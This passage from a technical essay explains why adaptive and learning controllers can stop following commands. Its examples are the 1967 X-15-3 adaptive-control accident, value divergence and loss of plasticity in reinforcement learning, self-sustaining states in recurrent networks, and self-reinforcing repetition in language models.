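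The system found the critical gain by raising the gain until a small oscillation appeared, rather than by calculating it. The designers had set the oscillation's frequency above those of the aircraft's natural motions and below those of its structural vibrations. A filter picked out signals near that frequency, and a rectifier converted them to a voltage proportional to their size. The gain changer compared this voltage with a fixed reference. If the oscillation was too large, its motors lowered the gain, and if it was too small, they raised it. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), give the design aim as a stability margin of nearly zero at all times.

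The X-15-3 mostly flew well. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere, and one said it left him time for "sightseeing". Only two lasting failures affected its performance in 65 flights.

But the gain changer responded to signals in its frequency band regardless of their source. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and stick movements all contain some energy in that band, so they could lower the gain below its critical value. This was usually harmless because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain.

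Setting the gain too high was more dangerous. A large constant or slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation. The gain changer then measured too little oscillation and kept raising the gain past the critical value. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, and it sustained itself at that limit.

Engineers had met parts of this problem on the ground, where sharp stick movements lowered the gain too far. They added a high-pass filter and a limiter to the signal the gain changer used. The limiter reduced the influence of large inputs, but clipping a large signal also weakens any small signal carried with it. NASA does not connect this change with the later masking.

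A second repair addressed structural vibration. Shortly before the MH-96 first flew, an X-15 with the ordinary stability system set its horizontal tail vibrating in flight. The MH-96 used much higher gains, so to avoid exciting the same vibration it needed a very deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow range of frequencies. The filter delayed the signals, and the delay caused limit cycles. The engineers reached an acceptable compromise only after lowering both the maximum and minimum gain.

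### Two flights without roll control

The X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for pitch and roll. Moving them together pitched the aircraft, and moving them in opposite directions rolled it. Neither could move faster than 26 degrees per second.

Suppose the pitch controller commands 60 degrees per second from both surfaces, while the roll controller adds 5 to one and subtracts 5 from the other. The combined commands are 65 and 55, but both surfaces move at their limit of 26. This removes the difference between them that would roll the aircraft, so the aircraft responds only to the pitch command, even though the controller has also acted on the roll command.

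On two flights before the accident, the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available control. In the incident for which NASA printed the record, the pilot had commanded some roll and what the note calls a "rather modest" amount of pitch. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value for those conditions, so even a small input could saturate the electronics. The servo could not keep up, the lag weakened the damping in pitch, and the aircraft became unstable in roll. In both incidents, large constant or slowly changing signals had masked the oscillation that would normally have lowered the gain.

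The way the MH-96 was fitted made saturation more likely. Its electronics worked alongside the original mechanical linkage, so the pilot could always command more through the linkage than the electronics could handle. Designers had limited the electronic system's commands, but the pilot could bypass those limits with the stick.

So by November 1967 the aircraft had already shown the whole sequence twice, and recovered both times.

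### 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 to a planned 250,000 feet, with a full list of experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (2014), give this sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Release from the B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
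| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small attitude rockets |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains below their critical values. Thompson and Welsh judge that this would have mattered little in the atmosphere. It mattered at high altitude because the average gain also switched the attitude rockets on and off. The designers had taken a high gain as a sign of thin air, where the aircraft needed rockets to turn, so the rockets armed when the average gain rose to 90 per cent and disarmed when it fell to 60 per cent. The noise lowered the gain while the air was still thin, so the automatic rockets stayed off for nearly all of the flight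 above the atmosphere.

Adams had no indication of this. By bad luck, the rockets had just rearmed each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded. When he finally switched to the manual rocket control, he misread his attitude display and turned the aircraft further off its heading. The display had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues found that his control movements fitted the one not in use. Thirty-six seconds before he reported the spin, ground control told him he was in "real good shape".

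During the spin, the gains went from too low to their maximum, which was too high, because the spin rates and Adams's large stick commands masked the signals that normally lowered them. A circuit for detecting failed gyroscopes also switched off the yaw damping because the aircraft was turning faster than 20 degrees per second, which the circuit was set to treat as a fault.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. As it fell into denser air, its tail surfaces became more effective, so the critical gain dropped while the actual pitch gain stayed high. Seven seconds later, the limit cycle began. Thompson and Welsh describe the tail surfaces moving together in a sawtooth pattern, through a total of 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second. At that speed one sweep takes about 0.77 seconds, so there was time for about eleven full cycles before the aircraft broke up.

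For those 17 seconds, Adams had no effective control in pitch or roll and no automatic damping. The aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet, and he was killed.

The electrical disturbance ended 44 seconds before the limit cycle began, so it was not sustaining the oscillation. It is less certain what kept the pitch gain high; Thompson and Welsh attribute it to commands from either the system or the pilot. If the commands came from the system, the limit cycle maintained the gain that drove it and was a self-sustaining loop in the strict sense. If they came from the stick, part of the loop ran through the pilot, who might have broken it by easing the stick.

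### Three accounts of the accident

Engineers have explained the loss in three ways, from different evidence:

| Account | Evidence | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1971 note, which builds on Thompson and Welsh | Flight records, including surface movements and gains, and the X-15 simulator | Saturation in one axis removed control in the other, so motions left over from the spin persisted until the aircraft broke |
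| The MIT and Boeing simulation (2008) | Radio transcript, published aerodynamic data and a reconstruction of the MH-96 | The electrical disturbance changed the actuators more than the controller could accommodate |
| NASA's reanalysis (from 2014) | Reconstructed flight data and a new simulation of the adaptive system | Untested equipment, poor warnings and the control system combined, and the limit cycle broke the aircraft |

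Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky ran the simulation for *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They believed that the flight data were unavailable, and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude, and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gain showed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings earlier in the flight or the recovery from the spin. They attribute the recovery to piloting techniques outside the controller's scope.

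The simulated aircraft never recovers from the spin, which is a serious gap because the fatal limit cycle on the real flight began after the spin had ended. The assumed fault also lasts to the end of the run, whereas the real disturbance was over before Adams reported the spin. Thompson and Welsh describe noise that lowered the gains, briefly disengaged the pitch and roll servos, and kept the rockets off. Nothing in their account suggests that one control surface lost four-fifths of its effect.

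Dydek and colleagues limit surface travel in their reconstruction to 30 degrees either way, but mention no limit on surface speed. In NASA's account, the surfaces' speed limit turned the instability into a sustained oscillation and took away the pilot's control. The reconstructed limit cycle may therefore have a different cause from the real one, even though Dydek and colleagues count it as a match.

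They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same 80 per cent loss, and concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. This conclusion goes well beyond what they tested. The new controller had been designed for a partial loss of effectiveness and for limits on surface travel, and those were exactly the problems simulated. An automatic outer loop also replaced the pilot, so nobody could misread a display. The result is good evidence that the new controller handles a damaged actuator better than the MH-96 did, but weak evidence about whether it would have saved Adams.

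Proofs that cover a hard limit on actuator speed came later. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presents an adaptive controller with a guarantee for that case, and notes that an earlier design by the same researchers allowed the speed to exceed the limit. It also warns that stopping the controller's running total from building up, a common remedy for saturation, can destabilise some adaptive systems.

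NASA's 2014 study, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014), aimed to resolve "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems had failed, including its adaptive controller. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), traces how failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments affected Adams's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. Orr, the technical lead, later worked on flight control for NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket that also has an adaptive controller.

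Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident mainly to causes outside the controller. Managers had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft nor ground control warned Adams that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

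Among the contributing factors, they list the MH-96's known tendency to enter limit cycles near maximum gain and a gain design that let a failure interfere with the pilot's control. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he took manual control of the rockets, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. They say the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if he had disengaged it.

The older and newer NASA accounts also differ over the final seconds. According to the 1971 note, the limit cycle removed the damping, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they broke the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues blame the loads produced by the oscillating surfaces. Thompson and Welsh include both effects. They say that the surface motion started and sustained a pitching oscillation and that the aircraft had lost its damping. Their account fits the recorded sequence best, although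 they do not show how much each effect contributed.

### Was it a failure of learning?

The strongest argument against blaming adaptation is that limit cycles can occur without it. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reported limit cycles, mainly in roll, from the first 45 X-15 flights, all of which took place before the MH-96 first flew. The structural filters added lag, and the speed limit on the tail surfaces added more during large movements. With enough lag, a fixed-gain controller could have oscillated in the same way. The violent motion left over from the spin could have started the oscillation even at a gain that was safe for small movements.

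This argument explains how the oscillation could lock in, but the gain still matters. According to Thompson and Welsh, all the gains had reached their maximum during the spin, and something then prevented the pitch gain from falling as it normally would. A fixed-gain controller set that high would also have been in danger, but no one would have chosen that setting for a dive into dense air. The adaptive system reached it because the signal it used to monitor its stability had been masked. To rule out adaptation as a contributing cause, one would have to show that the limit cycle would have occurred even at the gain a working gain changer would have set.

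The accident has long served as a warning about adaptive control. Dydek and colleagues, for example, wrote that it highlighted the MH-96's lack of a stability proof. The longer version of their paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), more tentatively describes how the controller "might have led" to the crash. The accident also carries unusual weight because, according to Dennehy and colleagues, it is the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

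The X-15-3 accident is a weaker example of learning gone wrong than its reputation suggests. The MH-96 adjusted one number per axis, between fixed limits, and lost the measurement that determined when the adjustment should stop. The systems in the Rohrs experiments, by contrast, drifted slowly through a set of equally good estimates. A proof of stability that ignored actuator speed, or assumed that the measurement was always available, would not have covered the MH-96's failure.

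The accident is much better evidence of what saturation does to a command, because the flight records show the loss of control directly and the same thing happened on a smaller scale in the two earlier incidents. Several of the remedies Thompson and Welsh proposed have nothing to do with learning. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this problem, and an electric stick with no mechanical linkage could have kept the servos from saturating. They still concluded that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because its designers had meant it to work despite such practical compromises.

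## Reinforcement learners that train on their own estimates and data

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the policy. It observes the state of the system and picks an action, and the learner then receives a reward, which is a single number. The learner adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward *t* steps away weighted by γᵗ. The discount γ is usually just below 1. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return from each state. When a program has both, the policy is called the actor and the value function is called the critic.

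Operators can command such a system in two ways. They can give the command to the policy as an input, as when a robot dog follows a joystick. Or, where the reward defines the task, they can change the reward, which changes the behaviour only if the learner can still learn from the new reward.

Two loops in this arrangement can run away. The learner trains its value estimates on other value estimates, so an error can reinforce itself. The policy also determines which states the learner sees, so a poor policy can produce data that keep it poor. A deep reinforcement learner also has far more to adjust than the MH-96 did, since it adjusts all the weights of a neural network, often without limits on their values.

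### Value estimates trained on value estimates

Waiting for the full return before correcting an estimate is slow, so temporal-difference learning corrects it after a single step. It adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state and moves the old estimate towards that sum. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the training target contains another estimate.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, worked out when the procedure settles, and a two-state example of theirs makes it fail. The learner stores one number, θ, and values the first state at θ and the second at 2θ. The first state always leads to the second. Every reward is zero, so the correct answer is θ = 0. If the learner updates only the first transition, with step size α, each update gives

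θ ← θ + α(0 + γ·2θ − θ) = θ[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.098, and θ grows about a hundredfold in 50 updates. Each update moves the first state's value towards a target of 1.98θ, but changing θ also moves the target almost twice as far in the same direction. This growth occurs for any γ above 0.5 and any nonzero starting value.

Updating the second state as well can stop the growth. Suppose that this state leads back to itself nine times in ten and otherwise ends the episode. An average update there multiplies θ by 1 − 4α(1 − 0.9γ), or about 0.956. The outcome then depends on how often the learner updates each state:

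| Updates of the second state per update of the first | Factor per round | Size of θ after 50 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.098 | 107 |
| 1 | 1.050 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.004 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.703 | practically 0 |

The system itself visits the second state ten times for each visit to the first, so a learner that updates states as it meets them converges. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved more generally that, when estimates are linear in their weights, learning converges if the states appear in the data as often as they occur when the system runs. It can diverge if something else sets those frequencies.

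The example combines three ingredients, which textbooks call the deadly triad. With function approximation, states share weights, so a change to one estimate changes others. Bootstrapping puts those other estimates into the training target. Off-policy data come from a source other than the policy the learner is evaluating, so the corrections arrive in the wrong proportions. Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth in this example, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) warns that two may be enough for instability in other cases.

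### Runaway values in deep networks

Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games in the 2010s, contain all three ingredients and still work. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues investigated why in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018). They trained the system on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any larger estimate "soft divergence".

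No run diverged without limit, but 61 per cent of the runs with basic Q-learning produced impossible values. Estimates often passed a million and then typically fell back below 100. In the two-state example, estimates also grow at first and later return to zero if the learner has a second adjustable number. These runaways were therefore mostly not self-sustaining, although agents tended to play worse in runs that had them. In a few runs, the agent played reasonably well with values around 1,000, which suggests that its estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

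Each ingredient affected how often basic Q-learning produced impossible values:

| Change | Share of runs before | Share of runs after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten real rewards in each target instead of one (less bootstrapping) | 94% | 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% | 67% |
| Heavier replay of surprising transitions (more off-policy) | 52% | 77% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to confuse states less, so the result for network size surprised them. The larger networks still played better.

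One remedy is a target network, an older copy of the value network that supplies the targets and is updated only at intervals. Another is to correct overestimation, which arises because a learner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. With this correction alone, 33 per cent of runs still produced impossible values. Double Q-learning combines the correction with a target network, and about 10 per cent of its runs produced such values.

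A target network doesn't remove the cause. In the two-state example, if the learner refreshes the copy every 50 updates, θ still grows without limit, only more slowly. Between refreshes it approaches a fixed target of 1.98 times the copy, so it roughly doubles in 50 updates instead of growing a hundredfold. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved that several linear learners converge with a penalty on large weights, though to a somewhat different answer. Gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning change the update itself, and *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) calls them the two most important solutions for evaluating a policy. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, practitioners had not widely adopted such methods by 2018.

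Newer learners often make several updates per measurement so that they need less data, but this brings the problem back. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, ran 612 training runs on simulated robots, using large critics without the usual normalisation. A guard stopped any run whose critic loss or values exploded. On a two-legged walker with four updates per measurement, it stopped 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed. In most of the others, the critic's values were still climbing when the experiment ended. Critics of ordinary size stayed bounded on the same task even at sixteen updates per measurement, though those runs were shorter.

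Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced the number of stopped runs from 17 of 32 to none, but it also lowered the median return.

These runs don't establish the title's claim that growing values are not recoverable, because the guard ended each run at its threshold, before anyone could see whether the values would come back down. Many of the Atari runs had recovered from larger values, but they used a different algorithm and limited rewards, so they don't show that the walkers would have recovered.

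### A policy that selects its own data

The second loop can trap a learner even when it doesn't compute any of its estimates from another. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. Route A works 80 per cent of the time and route B 50 per cent. The robot tries each once and from then on takes the route with the better average. There is a 10 per cent chance that A fails on its first trial and B succeeds. A's average is then 0, and B's always stays above 0 because it includes that first success, so the robot never tries A again. It keeps using B even if roadworks later cut B's success rate to 5 per cent.

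Occasional random actions would free this robot, and they serve the same purpose as persistent excitation in adaptive control. The second loop can also cause divergence when the learner uses a value function. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* proves this for a learner that always takes the action that currently looks best and waits for complete returns instead of bootstrapping. With a fixed policy, the same learner performs ordinary gradient descent and converges.

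Robots that train in simulation and go on learning on hardware are exposed to both loops. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes a "downward spiral". The real machine behaves differently from the simulator, so the critic overrates some actions. The actor shifts towards those actions and takes the robot into states with little data, where the critic is even less accurate. In a simulated race car with only a mild mismatch, a standard learner's critic came to overrate actions widely as the driving got worse.

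Their analysis gives a bound on how far the critic's error distorts one update of the actor:

distortion ≤ β · *C* · *q*ᴹ · *e*

Here *e* is the critic's error, *q* is the fraction of it that remains after one critic update, *M* is the number of critic updates per actor update, β is the actor's step size, and *C* measures how strongly the actor's update depends on the critic. If each critic update removes 5 per cent of the error, 95 per cent remains when *M* is 1 and 36 per cent when *M* is 20. Raising *M* separates the time scales of the critic and the actor, as engineers advise for adaptive controllers.

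The bound assumes that *q* is below 1, meaning that the critic would settle if the actor stopped changing. The critic in the two-state example would not settle even then. When *q* is above 1, waiting longer between actor updates increases the distortion, so slowing the actor remedies the spiral but doesn't help when the critic diverges by itself.

In more than 100 training runs, As and colleagues tested the idea on an arm lifting a cube, a four-legged robot following joystick commands, and a fast model car parking. Learning was stable when they kept or preloaded older data, slowed the actor, and restored the optimiser and target network from the simulation stage. Common defaults, such as using only new data or updating actor and critic together, could make it unstable. The data are unusually good for hardware, but each experiment had three seeds, and a person reset the robot after every episode,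 which is help that a robot working alone would not have.

Learning on hardware can also be more resilient than the theory suggests. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) describes a soft robot that learned to balance in a single episode without simulation. Halfway through, the experimenters buckled half of its actuators or broke them with a bolt cutter, and the final result was nearly the same. This is strong evidence of adaptation to one abrupt change, but a single episode provides little evidence about months of learning.

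*SCQ* (2026) attributes the limited generalisation of other real-robot learners mainly to unstable value estimates. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of published results and supports the case for a new stabilised method.

### Policy collapse and loss of plasticity

Many robots and language models train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which avoids much of the off-policy problem by using fresh data from a recent policy. PPO makes several updates on each batch of data. For each recorded action, it divides the new policy's probability of taking that action by the old policy's. Once an update has moved this ratio about 20 per cent away from 1 (a typical setting), that action no longer contributes to moving it further in the same direction.

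Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps and averaged the results over 100 runs. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. In a second experiment, they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, so nothing outside the learner changed. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million the ant failed in every episode.

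They call the underlying problem loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn from new data. Most units in the ant's network had become dormant, hardly ever producing an output. Plasticity also declined without reinforcement learning. A network that learned to tell apart one pair of image classes after another reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did at best slightly better than a simple linear model. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar decline in value-based learners that cycled through a series of Atari games.

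PPO's limit on policy change does not prevent the collapse. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) traces this failure to the network's internal features. The limit stops updates for an action from pushing that action's probability further, but updates for other actions still change it through the shared weights. When the features no longer distinguish states well, these indirect changes can dominate. The paper reports that the resulting collapse is irrecoverable because the network has lost the capacity to learn a better policy.

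A newer explanation is that training can become unstable as exploration narrows. On continuous tasks, PPO usually draws each action *a* from a bell curve, and the learner adjusts both its mean μ and its width σ. As the policy becomes more certain, σ shrinks. The logarithm of the action's probability contains the term −(*a* − μ)²/2σ², whose curvature in μ is 1/σ². Gradient descent with step size η on a curve with curvature λ multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it behaves like the bare control loop with a gain of ηλ and becomes unstable when ηλ exceeds 2. With λ = 1/σ², a tenfold drop in σ raises the gain a hundredfold.

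In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) proved versions of these scaling laws for PPO and confirmed them by repeatedly resetting σ during training on a simulated arm. They then repeated the ant experiment with changing friction and found that reward and σ collapsed together.

### Remedies and a dispute over why they work

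Dohare and colleagues tested two remedies on the ant. L2 regularisation pulls all weights towards zero at every step. It prevented most of the decline, but when friction was constant, the weights became so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. A replaced unit starts with no influence on the output, so the change doesn't disturb what the network has learned. In one image experiment, it replaced about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512. With continual backpropagation and a little L2 regularisation, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. Without L2 regularisation, the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

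In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a method that recycles dormant units. A simpler option is to keep every weight within fixed bounds. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this let PPO keep improving on several simulated robots where it otherwise declined. The comparison left out the robots on which PPO had not collapsed, so it doesn't show how the bounds affect performance when they are unnecessary.

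Grieco and colleagues dispute the advantage of continual backpropagation. The original ant comparison included exploration noise, and the methods had ended up with different amounts of it. When they removed the noise and compared the final policies, the one trained with continual backpropagation earned about 20 per cent less reward than the one trained with L2 regularisation alone. Standard PPO did as well as L2 regularisation once they made its σ follow the same path as σ under L2 regularisation. They conclude that σ fully explains why the remedies work.

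That conclusion is too broad, because the image classifiers also lost plasticity and they have no σ. It does fit the ant, and it is a good reason to record σ in every such experiment.

Resetting σ helps a policy adapt. Grieco and colleagues locked one joint of a simulated arm after training and let the learner continue. With σ reset to its starting value, the learner solved the new task within 100 iterations. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm with 50 target positions. The policy with the reset scored 0.045 on a combined measure of accuracy, compared with about −0.01 for those without it. They tested one trained policy per method, and all the learning took place in simulation.

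Few researchers have studied loss of plasticity in physical machines that learn. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) notes that few continual-learning methods have been applied to physical systems, and *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds little work on the problem in flying robots.

### Diverging is different from ceasing to learn

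A learner whose values diverge keeps changing its weights, often by large amounts. Suppose the operator of the two-state system introduces a reward of 1 for the first transition after θ has reached 1,000. The next update adds 98 from the learner's own estimate and 0.1 from the reward. The learner receives the new instruction correctly, but the instruction accounts for only about a thousandth of the change.

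A learner that has lost plasticity has the opposite problem. A dormant unit of the most common type outputs zero, and while it does, errors don't change its incoming weights. The operator's new reward therefore creates a large error but barely changes the network. Old skills may survive, so a robot dog might still follow the joystick but fail to learn a quieter walk. But if every unit in a layer is dormant, the output no longer depends on the input, and the joystick stops working too.

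Dormant units alone don't prove that learning has stopped. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, critics for a simulated running robot kept learning with more than three quarters of their units dormant, and the guard stopped none of those runs. Policies can also stop improving for reasons outside the network. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) cites work that traces some PPO plateaus to batches too small to represent the objective.

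In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured value divergence and loss of plasticity in the same learners. They tracked the largest value estimates and tested how much of a small artificial error the critic could remove in a fixed number of updates. The learners controlled three simulated bodies, with random noise added to their sensors or actions. On a four-legged runner with heavy sensor noise, values diverged and training never recovered. On a walking humanoid with the same noise, values did not diverge, but performance was still poor. Bordne and Biedenkapp concluded that divergence is catastrophic, whereas loss of plasticity alone tends to cause a gradual decline.

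Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps helped with both divergence and loss of plasticity, and its advantage grew with sensor noise. Layer normalisation mainly prevented divergence and allowed some loss of plasticity. Combining resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of sensor noise. A full reset also discards the current policy. Relearning it takes extra time in a simulator, but a walking robot would have to learn to stand again.

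Preventing collapse may not restore the ability to adapt. In another version of the ant experiment, Grieco and colleagues let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the ant's reward stayed slightly above 2,000 as the friction changed, while the successful methods reached about 4,000.

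## When internal memory outweighs the command: recurrent networks and language-model agents

A network with frozen weights can still stop following commands if its own earlier state is part of its input. Engineers call such a network recurrent. The smallest one has a single unit:

*x*(*t* + 1) = tanh(*wx*(*t*) + *u*)

Here *x* is the unit's state, *u* is the command, and *w* is the strength of the unit's connection to itself. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

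Suppose *w* is 0.5 and two copies of the unit receive the same command, one starting at 1 and the other at −1. Tanh never widens the gap between two numbers, so the gap between the copies at least halves at every step. After ten steps it is at most 0.002, and the command alone determines the state.

At *w* = 2 the unit can hold a state by itself. If it receives a positive command for a few steps and the command then returns to zero, the state settles at about 0.96 and stays there, because tanh(2 × 0.96) is again 0.96. The unit can also hold a state of −0.96. A mildly negative command doesn't move it from the upper state to the lower one. A command of −0.5 only lowers the upper state to 0.80, and it returns to 0.96 when the command ends.

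A state *x* maintains itself if *x* = tanh(*wx* + *u*). It is about to disappear when a small deviation from it neither grows nor shrinks, which happens when *w*(1 − *x*²) = 1. Solving both equations gives *x* = √(1 − 1/*w*) and *u* = artanh *x* − *wx*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *w* = 2, *x* ≈ 0.71 and *u* ≈ 0.88 − 1.41 = −0.53.

| Self-connection *w* | States that persist without a command | Command needed to leave the upper state |
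|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none except 0 | no upper state to leave |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | below −0.21 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | below −0.53 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | below −1.30 |
| 4 | ±0.999 | below −2.15 |

The command also has to last long enough to bring the state below zero. At *w* = 2, a command of −0.6 takes twelve steps to do this. If the operator removes the command after eleven steps, the state climbs back to 0.96.

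### Hebbian learning deepens the trap

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. For the single unit, such a rule could add 0.01 · *x*(*t* + 1) · *x*(*t*) to *w* at each step. The product is positive in both stuck states, since −0.96 times −0.96 is also positive, so *w* rises in either one. After about a hundred steps, *w* has gone from 2 to 3, and a command of −1, which would have freed the unit at the start, can no longer free it.

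The rule can also create the trap while the unit is following a command. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5, where the command alone determines the unit's state, and the operator holds the command at 1. The state stays near 0.9 or above, and *w* passes 1 after about 60 steps and 2 after about 160. If the operator then sets the command to zero, the unit doesn't respond, and its state stays near 0.96.

*Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013) describes Hebbian learning as a positive feedback loop that can destabilise simulated networks. In the paper's simulations of recurrent networks of spiking neurons, a stabilising mechanism kept activity low only if it detected changes in firing rate within seconds to minutes.

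The stabilising mechanisms that biologists have measured are much slower. In synaptic scaling, for example, a neuron adjusts the strength of its incoming connections to restore its usual activity. *Models of Metaplasticity* gives this process a time constant of about a day in laboratory cultures and two to three days in living animals. Such slow correction would be a problem in the single unit. If a mechanism checked *w* only once every 1,000 steps, *w* would have climbed from 2 to about 12 by the first check, and the unit would need a command of about −9.5 to leave the upper state.

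To resolve the mismatch, *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017) proposed that the brain also has rapid compensatory processes. One candidate weakens the connections to a neuron after it fires rapidly. The argument is partly indirect because it relies on the failure of models that lack such processes. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* objects that those models typically assume learning never pauses, whereas the brain tightly regulates when its connections change. The equivalent in a machine is to switch learning off when it isn't needed, much as Åström advised for adaptive controllers with too little excitation.

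### The echo state property

Engineers who use recurrent networks for prediction and control can rule out such traps in advance by checking for the echo state property. As defined in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025), the property requires that, for every bounded sequence of inputs, any two starting states lead to the same long-run behaviour. Each state is then "a function of the inputs alone" (*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, 2026).

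A network has the property if ‖*W*‖*L* < 1, where *W* is the matrix of internal connection strengths, ‖*W*‖ is the most it can stretch the difference between two states, and *L* is the steepest slope of the squashing function, which is 1 for tanh. For a single tanh unit, the condition reduces to *w* between −1 and 1, and the proof is the halving argument above.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) calls it "far from being sharp". For example, suppose a network has two units, where the first receives twice the state of the second and the second receives only the command. ‖*W*‖ is then 2, yet the starting state has no effect after two steps. A looser test uses the spectral radius, the rate at which differences grow when *W* is applied repeatedly. *Echo State Networks* (2019) cites experiments in which a radius below 1 was enough,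 but bases its own stability proof on the stricter condition.

A memory that fades can't hold an instruction either. If an operator sends a stop command to a unit with *w* = 0.5 and then sends nothing more, less than a thousandth of the signal is left after ten steps. A machine that should stay stopped needs some memory that persists, like the unit at *w* = 2.

The property also guarantees less when a network receives its own output as input, because the 2019 paper's definition for such networks lets the state depend on past outputs as well as past commands. If the outputs sustain themselves, the network can satisfy the definition without following the operator's commands.

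### Why language models repeat themselves

Language models depend heavily on their own output. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The weights don't change between runs, so the model's working memory is the text, which includes both the user's instruction and the model's earlier output.

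A repeated phrase makes its own repetition more likely even if the model predicts perfectly. Suppose that one training text in a thousand repeats a phrase for ever, and that in all the others a phrase that has just occurred comes again three times in ten. Each repeat is evidence that the present text is of the endless kind:

| Repeats so far | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
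| 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.996 |

The calculation is sound for text that somebody else wrote, but in the model's own text, a few accidental repeats become evidence for more repetition.

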